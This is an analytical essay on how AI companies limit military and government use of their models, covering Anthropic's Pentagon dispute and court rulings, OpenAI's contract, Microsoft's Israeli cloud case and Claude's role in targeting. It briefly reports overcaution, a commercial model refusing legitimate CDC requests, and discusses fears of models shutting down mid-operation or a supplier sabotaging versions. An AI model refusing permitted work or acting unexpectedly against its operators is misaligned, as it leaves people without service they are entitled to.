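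Officials had a practical complaint besides the argument that elected governments should set the limits. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier, or to have Claude block something unexpectedly. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned Hegseth that the department was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". A military that depends on one supplier has reason to worry about that company's rules, even if it agrees with them.

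### Anthropic's two exclusions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its chatbot portal and told the company to drop all its usage restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's policy for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations, which its 2024 exceptions for government agencies had not. The company agreed to remove most of the restrictions but refused to remove the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

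Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. That objection should weaken as models improve. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly technical, since Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model would make that problem worse, and only Congress could solve it.

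The official who complained to Axios about grey areas had a point. Warships have long carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few people would want a sailor to approve each shot. An analyst who studies foreign propaganda will also collect posts by Americans who share it. Anthropic offered exceptions, but according to Michael's court declaration, its leaders told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get one. No commander could accept that during a battle. A ban with carefully written definitions and no exceptions would have been less flexible, but officials would not have had to call Anthropic.

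Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation. It also had no means of blocking one. The court described the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot read users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude to sift through Americans' location data, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak or a lawsuit.

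The Pentagon nevertheless fought hard to remove the two bans. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that the company endangers national security. A judge struck down the designation in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but a different court upheld the blacklisting in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Hegseth may have cared mainly about the principle that no supplier should hold a veto. But officials also had reason to take the bans seriously, because military lawyers read contracts, and an employee who reports a breach has a much stronger case when the limit is in writing.

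### What OpenAI's agreement permits

OpenAI signed its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026 and explained it the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that OpenAI says the contract protects, and quotes some of the contract. The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds limits, most of which repeat what the law or the department's own policy already requires.

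| Stated red line | Published contract wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and, since 2 March, no deliberate tracking of them, even with purchased data | Collection that the department considers incidental |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Any case where none of them requires it |
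| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Any decision that needs no such approval |

The weapons clause is the weakest, because the department writes much of the policy it refers to. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the published text gives a version date only for the weapons directive. It cites the surveillance laws by name and year of passage, and Congress has amended them many times since.

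The surveillance clause became much stronger on 2 March, when OpenAI and the Pentagon added the ban on deliberately tracking Americans with bought data. This limit probably goes further than existing law, which allows the department to buy such data. Officials could still argue over its meaning, because the new paragraph opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance. A system that gathered Americans' messages while looking for foreigners might fall outside the ban. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

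Biddle concluded that the deal's wording allows any use the government considers legal. This is fair for weapons and automated decisions, but it seems too harsh for the amended surveillance clause. OpenAI can also say it never relied on wording alone. It runs the model in the cloud rather than on devices, keeps its own safety software in place, and has employees with security clearance working alongside the users. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. In principle a drone could take orders from a distant data centre by radio, but an enemy can jam the link, so keeping the model in the cloud is a real obstacle to such weapons.

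OpenAI claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Its contract has less clear prohibitions than Anthropic's did but better means of noticing a breach, if the arrangements work as OpenAI describes. Outsiders cannot check whether they do. In the version of the contract that Biddle obtained, the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The xAI and Google papers released so far contain no such section. The cleared engineers also have conflicting jobs, because they are supposed to make the system useful to combat commands and to notice when those commands misuse it.

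OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it. The company would first have to prove, against the department's lawyers, that a use was unlawful or that department policy forbade it. A supplier whose contract banned the use outright would only have to prove that the use took place.

By May 2026 the Pentagon had similar deals with eight companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Warren, the Pentagon said the deals allowed "lawful operational use" and gave Congress no further detail. She asked for the full text of each contract, whether the terms differ, and whether they permit incidental surveillance. People who trust elected governments to set these limits have as much reason as she does to want answers, because Congress cannot fill gaps in the law without knowing which uses the contracts allow.

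### Refusals built into the model

Refusals trained into a model work without anyone monitoring them, because the training stays with the model on a secret network. For example, Biddle reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT will not rank enemy fighters for drone strikes.

Refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. Disease specialists presumably ask questions that would look alarming from an anonymous user. An intelligence analyst who needs a summary of captured bomb-making notes has the same problem, so a defence ministry can reasonably want a model that refuses less than the public one.

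The Pentagon appears to have wanted far weaker limits. A contract document released to The Intercept defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The definition appears among the items OpenAI was to deliver, in an update numbered P00003. In a separate paper, signed with the government on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with that number.

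OpenAI says the released document was an early draft, and that the department agreed to remove the phrase after the company rejected it. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The government's handling of the request makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not final and that the correct one would follow.

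The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed. The final text would settle this, but the government blacked out everything under the same heading in the version dated 27 February. The phrase is also vague. OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off", but a model that refused only one request in ten thousand could satisfy both that statement and the Pentagon's draft.

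Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards. She also objected to companies setting such limits at all, because states are responsible for targeting decisions in war. Khlaaf is one of the harshest critics of military AI, but she agrees with Hegseth on that point, although she would presumably want the state to accept much tighter rules.

Even a strict model will miss some of the worst uses, because a request often doesn't reveal the purpose behind it. Mass surveillance consists largely of small, ordinary tasks, such as summarising a person's posts or matching a name to an address. A model that accepted these tasks could help build files on a million people, but refusing them all would make it useless for checking job applicants. Autonomous weapons may be somewhat easier to recognise, but a model that only labels objects in a video can't detect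 whether a person or a missile acts on the label.

The customer can also choose a different model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, so they would find most refusals in advance. A model does not change once they install it, so a refusal they have accepted will last until the next version arrives, which could be soon under Hegseth's timetable.

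Suppliers should tell a military customer in writing what the model will refuse. An unannounced refusal during an operation could get people killed, and it would give some support to Michael's fear that a supplier's model might contain "hidden biases". The supplier has no good reason to surprise its customer. The Pentagon could still reject the model, but it would know which refusals it objected to.

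### Records of use and Microsoft's Israeli customer

On an ordinary commercial service, an AI company can run software that scores requests for signs of harm and sometimes blocks the requests. Anthropic's national security models use a reduced version that scores prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Even a supplier that hosts the customer's data on its own servers may have promised not to look at it, as Microsoft had.

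In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes a system that collected millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank. According to leaked documents reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), Azure's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, although some of it may have belonged to units other than 8200. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

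Microsoft had already investigated once, and announced in May 2025 that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in the government cloud that other companies ran for Israel. The warning was accurate but doesn't explain what the review missed, because the Guardian's report concerned data on Microsoft's own servers.

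Microsoft hired Covington & Burling, the law firm that had reviewed Monitor Group's work for Gaddafi, to investigate the new allegations. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he explained that the investigators never opened the customer's files and used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. These showed the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services and supported parts of the Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

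Microsoft probably held many of the same business records in May. Those records could confirm a specific accusation, but nobody at headquarters seems to have suspected the problem from the records alone. A company that will not read customers' files can still look at what they buy and how much. An intelligence unit's purchase of a very large amount of storage, together with translation and transcription tools, would have justified asking what it was for.

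Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft later examined whether its Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. The head of that office, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and several governance managers also left. McKinsey's local partners in China and Saudi Arabia were similarly close to their clients. Security clearances make oversight harder, since an employee who learns how a military uses the software may break the law by telling a manager abroad.

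Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises to review how the company oversees clearances in some countries outside the United States. It also promises closer checks before signing national security contracts, new reviews when circumstances change, clearer guidance to staff and an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. These measures would have helped, but none would let Microsoft see the stored calls. The new reviews would have helped most, because the reported storage began in 2022 and the war in Gaza began the following year.

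Microsoft had good reasons not to look at the unit's data. Hospitals, courts and newspapers also keep files on Azure, and few would stay if Microsoft opened a customer's data whenever a journalist made an accusation. But this meant that Microsoft enforced a ban on mass surveillance without establishing exactly what the unit had stored. Giving the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the rules was a reasonable substitute, because a customer that could not answer would lose the service without Microsoft having to open its files.

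Microsoft's cut-off may not have changed what Unit 8200 could do. Israeli officials said the unit had backed up the data beforehand, according to Lawfare, and the Guardian's sources said it planned to move the data to Amazon. Globes reports that Amazon's and Google's contracts with Israel are believed to make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. For all three companies, then, the terms agreed at the start largely decided what they could do later.

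Israel has an elected government, so Microsoft could be accused of overruling voters. Smith anticipated this objection by saying that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and could decide what to sell. A better answer in this case is that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israel's national elections.

### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Claude is one of the AI tools in that system. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that these tools help to generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) adds that Maven ranks targets by importance and helps to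 match weapons to them. The reports do not separate Claude's part from that of the other tools. Scientific American describes Claude's role as summarising information and says it cannot fire weapons.

On the first day a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International counted more than 150 dead, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The Pentagon opened an investigation but has not publicly accepted responsibility. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a New York Times report that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike.

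Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei in June whether Claude had played a part in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had, adding, "We don't have access." He also said Anthropic's policies had not been broken, because a human makes the final decision, and he thought that principle had been obeyed.

The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether the principle was obeyed if he did not know how the military used the model. Amodei may have meant that the Pentagon's procedures require people to approve all strikes, in which case he was inferring compliance from the rules. That inference is plausible, but a supplier that relies on it is trusting the customer's account, much as the Treasury trusted Peter Collins of PwC.

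The pace of the bombing also makes it hard to know how much scrutiny a human decision involved. Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, one every 86 seconds on average, and 13,000 by 6 April. Many officers work at once and planners prepare some targets long before a war, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on the school. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" at such speeds. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, worried that officers would use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

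If the data were out of date, a person could have reviewed the strike carefully and still been wrong to approve it. Suppose an old record listed the school as part of a military site. A model that summarised the record would repeat the mistake, and an officer who checked the summary against the same record would find that they matched. The officer's approval protects civilians only if the officer also checks a source the model did not use, such as a recent photograph.

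Neither of Anthropic's exclusions covers this situation. Maven is not a fully autonomous weapon as long as a person approves the strike, and the surveillance exclusion protects Americans, not Iranians. With full access to the Pentagon's logs, Anthropic would probably have found a permitted use. Amodei accepts this, and told Bloomberg that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers" and that a stronger American military deters wars, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

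His position is consistent, and many people who think elected governments should run wars will share it. But Anthropic banned the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because Claude is unreliable, and an unreliable summary can also mislead a person who has a minute to read it. A limit that addressed this danger would set conditions on human review, such as a second source for every target and a minimum time for checking buildings that civilians might use. The military would have to write those conditions, since it knows how targeting works, but Anthropic could share what it knows about the errors Claude tends to make.

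### When the supplier cannot see the use

The usefulness of each limit on a classified network depends on who has to act for it to work.

| Limit | Who has to act | Value when the supplier sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A flat ban in the contract | The customer's lawyers, or an employee who reports a breach | Moderate, because it gives honest officials a clear rule and others something to cite |
| An "all lawful uses" term | Congress and the courts | Low as a supplier's limit, because it adds almost nothing to the law |
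| Refusals in the model | Nobody, once the customer installs the model | Good against requests that are plainly harmful, poor against large programmes made of ordinary tasks |
| Records of use | Whoever can read them | None for the supplier, but possibly high for an official inspector |

Asking informally is a poor substitute for access. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He listed the incident among his reasons for distrusting the company, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Other suppliers will have noticed that such questions can cause distrust. A company that wants to know how the military uses its model needs a contractual right to ask, agreed before any dispute arises.

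Someone other than the supplier could check whether the limits hold. The version of Claude that the Pentagon uses already records a risk score for each prompt, and those scores presumably stay with the government or its contractors. The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside the department, could review the highest scores and report to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces. Elected officials would then enforce the limits, which should satisfy people who object to companies policing an army. The main drawbacks are that reviews would come weeks after the event and that an administration could appoint an inspector who did not want to find violations.

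Suppliers would still need some information to correct their models. A contract could require the Pentagon to tell a cleared employee of the supplier whenever an investigation found that the model had contributed to civilian deaths, and what kind of error it had made. The employee would not need the location or the plan of the operation. Under such a clause, Anthropic would learn whether Claude had summarised an outdated record of the school in Minab, and could test its newer models for the same mistake.

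## Refusing or leaving a government client

A supplier that falls out with a private client loses the fees and may face a lawsuit. A government client can also arrest the supplier's staff, forbid other companies to deal with it, withhold export licences, or order it to keep supplying.

Advisory firms have rarely found out how much business they would lose by refusing a government client. Some stopped working for South African state bodies, but only after scandals there. McKinsey says it turned down the Saudi justice, interior and defence ministries, and it kept much other work in the kingdom, so a quiet refusal before the work starts may lose a firm little business. Refusing a government is harder for a supplier that already works for it, as McKinsey and BCG found when the US Senate asked about their Saudi work.

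### Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund and the US Senate

In June 2023 the PGA Tour, which runs men's professional golf in the United States, announced a deal with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which had been funding a rival league. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal began examining the fund's wider aims in the United States. The fund's governor would not testify. That November the subcommittee subpoenaed four of the fund's American advisers: McKinsey, BCG, the communications firm Teneo and the investment bank M. Klein and Company.

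The fund obtained a Saudi court order barring the firms from releasing its information. The firms then told the senators that complying could send their employees in the kingdom to prison. The leaders of all four firms testified in February 2024, including Rich Lesser for BCG and Bob Sternfels for McKinsey. The firms had handed over some records but withheld much of what the subcommittee wanted. Blumenthal objected that they were putting a foreign client's orders above an American subpoena.

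The danger to staff was probably real, since Saudi courts have sentenced people to decades in prison for tweets. But the firms also had a commercial reason to accept the Saudi position, because the fund was one of the region's most valuable clients. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

The fund's leverage over the firms came from arrangements that look routine. Its contracts were under Saudi law, much as a French ministry would want French law, so Saudi judges could decide what the firms had to keep secret. The firms also had large offices in Riyadh. Since 2024, Saudi Arabia has generally required foreign companies to base their regional headquarters in the kingdom if they want state contracts, which puts more of their staff within reach of its courts. A firm can move files abroad much faster than it can move Saudi employees with families in the kingdom.

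A firm could reduce this leverage before signing. It could ask for the contract to be governed by a neutral country's law, with disputes arbitrated abroad, and for a clause allowing it to answer lawful demands from its own legislature. It could also keep sensitive files and most of the team elsewhere. These steps would not fully protect local staff, because a prosecutor in Riyadh could ignore the contract. But if the client refused the clause, the firm would at least learn early that it might have to choose between protecting its staff and complying with a subpoena.

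AI companies in the Gulf could face the same choice. If Congress subpoenaed OpenAI to find out which Emirati departments use its models, and Emirati law made the answer a state secret, OpenAI would have to weigh complying against the safety of any staff it had in Abu Dhabi. The state would also have leverage through the Stargate data centre, which OpenAI could not take with it if it left.

### How Washington punished Anthropic

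Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a democratic government can also punish its suppliers severely. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei about the two uses Anthropic would not allow, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

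Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, to obtain Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

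The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have required a firm that sold boots to the army to cancel its Claude subscription. Civilian agencies, including the Office of Personnel Management and the federal housing regulator, began cutting off Claude almost immediately.

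On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a provision of the 2011 defence budget act and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The two courts that later heard the case give different dates for this order, 5 and 6 March.

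Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2011 law, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk.

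Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about dealing with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a military agency. No consultancy that lost a ministry as a client had to worry about a government scaring off its other customers.

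Even so, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models. In April the company introduced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic block access to Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. No public evidence links this order to the Pentagon dispute. But it shows that a government has many ways to hurt an AI company, so a company that refuses one department must consider all the others.

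### Why the courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. The main evidence was the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same to a company that refused in private. Lin did not believe this, partly because Anthropic had held high-level security clearance for some time with the same limits.

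She also ruled that Anthropic had a right to notice and a chance to answer before the government acted. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to the model once the Pentagon installs it, and the government later stopped relying on Michael's claim. The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version, but accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed that danger, because a company planning sabotage could also agree to those terms.

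Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the 2011 law, which concerns "an adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She thought Congress had covert attacks in mind rather than a supplier arguing openly over terms. The department had also broken its own rules by letting Michael write the risk assessment, a job that belonged to the under secretary for intelligence, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his order to contractors.

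MLex (2026) reported that, while the Washington case was pending, the Pentagon argued that Lin's ruling had little bearing on it because the two designations rested on different laws, scopes and procedures. The difference in wording does matter, because the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so the government does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary.

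On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems created a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News reported that he took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make operations fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

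Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026), and Rao had described the technology as "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
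|---|---|---|
| Law | 2011 defence act | 2018 Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused its terms |
| Acting without warning | Unconstitutional, since nothing was urgent | Lawful on urgent security grounds |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Kept Claude out of the department's supply chain |

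The two clauses in dispute have little to do with the majority's reasonable fear of models shutting down. Only refusals trained into the model could make Claude stop working, not a contractual ban on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon tests each version before installing it. Rao's remark about black boxes applies to every company's models. Lin's account of the facts is therefore more convincing, although the Washington judges were applying a broader law and may have read it correctly.

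Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, doubts that they did. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the record of Congress's discussions suggests that Congress had other threats in mind. The lack of warning is also hard to reconcile with the same court's August ruling about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker. Lin cited that case for the rule that the government must notify a company before labelling it a security risk unless it can show a need to act urgently.

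On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it has overturned panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing that month.

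For now, contractors can use Claude for civilian customers but not in the Pentagon's systems. But a large contractor may find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a defence project. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

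### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. It added that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

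The government's best argument is about reliability, because it doesn't require anyone to think badly of Anthropic. A general planning an operation has to know whether the software will be available, and a supplier that refuses out of sincere conscience can cause as much trouble as a malicious one. Because the Pentagon depended on Claude, it also had no easy way around Anthropic's limits. Lawfare conceded that Claude posed real vendor reliability problems, but argued that the designation went beyond the law.

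*What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to Boeing selling an F-18 with a list of things the buyer can't bomb. The comparison works fairly well against the surveillance clause, which concerns what the government may do to people, but less well against the weapons clause. Boeing tells the air force how fast an F-18 can safely fly, and Anthropic was saying something similar about a model it thought too unreliable to choose targets. But an air force can decide to exceed the limit in an emergency and take responsibility, whereas Anthropic wanted a contractual ban. The article accepts that a private company may choose its customers.

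Anthropic's supporters in court included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology. ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect, and the dangers of applying AI to it. This answers part of the democratic argument, because if Congress has never voted on whether the military may use AI to analyse bought data about millions of Americans, "all lawful uses" leaves the choice to officials. Voters have some control over those officials but may never learn what the officials chose.

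Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and a former defence secretary, Leon Panetta, also supported Anthropic in briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Their support does not prove Anthropic right, but it suggests that people can respect civilian control of the military without siding with Hegseth.

Separating what the government may do from what a supplier must sell resolves much of the argument. An elected government can use AI for anything the law allows, and it can buy from a company that sets no conditions. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendor, and Amodei never claimed otherwise. A supplier should be free to refuse to make something it considers dangerous, as long as it says so before the customer depends on it. The government should then normally buy elsewhere. Hegseth went much further in his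 order to contractors, trying to deprive Anthropic of customers whose business had nothing to do with the military.

A supplier's right to refuse is hardest to defend when the government cannot buy elsewhere. If one company had the only model that could stop an attack on a country's power grid, its refusal would amount to a veto over national defence. Most people who support the right to refuse would probably want the government to be able to compel the company in that case. Using the Defense Production Act would be more honest than falsely accusing the company of sabotage, because the government would have to admit that it needed the company. Compelling engineers to build a weapon they think will malfunction is still a poor way to get a reliable one, so even then the government might do better to pay for testing and accept some delay.

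### What one refusal achieved

OpenAI and other rivals quickly took the work, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Google and Amazon, which are major investors in Anthropic and sell access to Claude. Since even they took the work, Anthropic had little hope of leaving the Pentagon without a model by refusing.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep Claude out of war, because the military kept using it in the bombing of Iran. The Pentagon took more than six months to get close to moving its classified work elsewhere, longer than a ministry would need to replace most consultants. But most of that work was never in dispute, so the delay is weak evidence of whether the refusal prevented the two uses Anthropic opposed.

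Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect on the terms its rivals got. The ban on deliberately tracking Americans that OpenAI won on 2 March was close to a term Anthropic had wanted. By then OpenAI was under heavy criticism from its own staff and the public, much of it because Anthropic had just refused. The ban has loopholes, and nobody can show that OpenAI wouldn't have won it anyway, but it is the clearest sign that a refusal can change what a competitor agrees to.

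The lawsuits also made public material that the Pentagon would not have published, including Michael's memo and the emails about contract language. Senators can now ask the other suppliers whether they accepted terms that Anthropic turned down. A consultancy that quietly declines a job leaves no such record, so the next firm may not know there was anything to object to.

However, other suppliers probably learned from the punishment to stay quiet. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Trade groups representing its competitors told her they feared similar treatment, and TechNet (2026) and other associations supported Anthropic again in Washington. After the September ruling, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, voiced concern in a statement by Jones (2026), *Tech Industry Concerned by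 DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*. Anthropic could withstand the punishment because it was growing very fast and earned most of its revenue elsewhere. A start-up with one large defence customer could not have, and would be wise to settle its limits before taking the contract.

A company might reasonably refuse even if it expects a rival to accept. It avoids doing the harm itself, and its engineers know their own model's faults better than they know those of a rival's model. But it shouldn't claim to have stopped the use. There is no public evidence that any of the eight companies' models has carried out mass surveillance of Americans or fired a weapon without human approval. But most of the contract text is secret, so there might be no public evidence even if one had.

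### When suppliers refuse together

A joint refusal would be much more effective than one company's. If every leading AI company declined to supply fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to use worse models or build its own. But American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements not to sell to a particular customer or to sell only on common terms.

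The nearest precedent also involved a government client. In 1983 about a hundred private lawyers in Washington who defended poor people at the city's expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would mean better justice for their clients. The Court had already rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

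AI companies could argue that refusing together would not get them a higher price. They could also cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi town. The companies' position is weaker than the residents' was, because they compete with one another and would be agreeing on what to sell. A court might still weigh the agreement's harms and benefits instead of condemning it automatically. But the companies' lawyers would be reluctant to be the first to test this, especially against a government that had just blacklisted a competitor.

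Limits on selling AI already attract this suspicion. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The Reason opinion article *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) called the project "a cartel" and warned that large companies could use talk of safety to shut out smaller ones, but it added that the arrangement might still be better than waiting for federal agencies to act.

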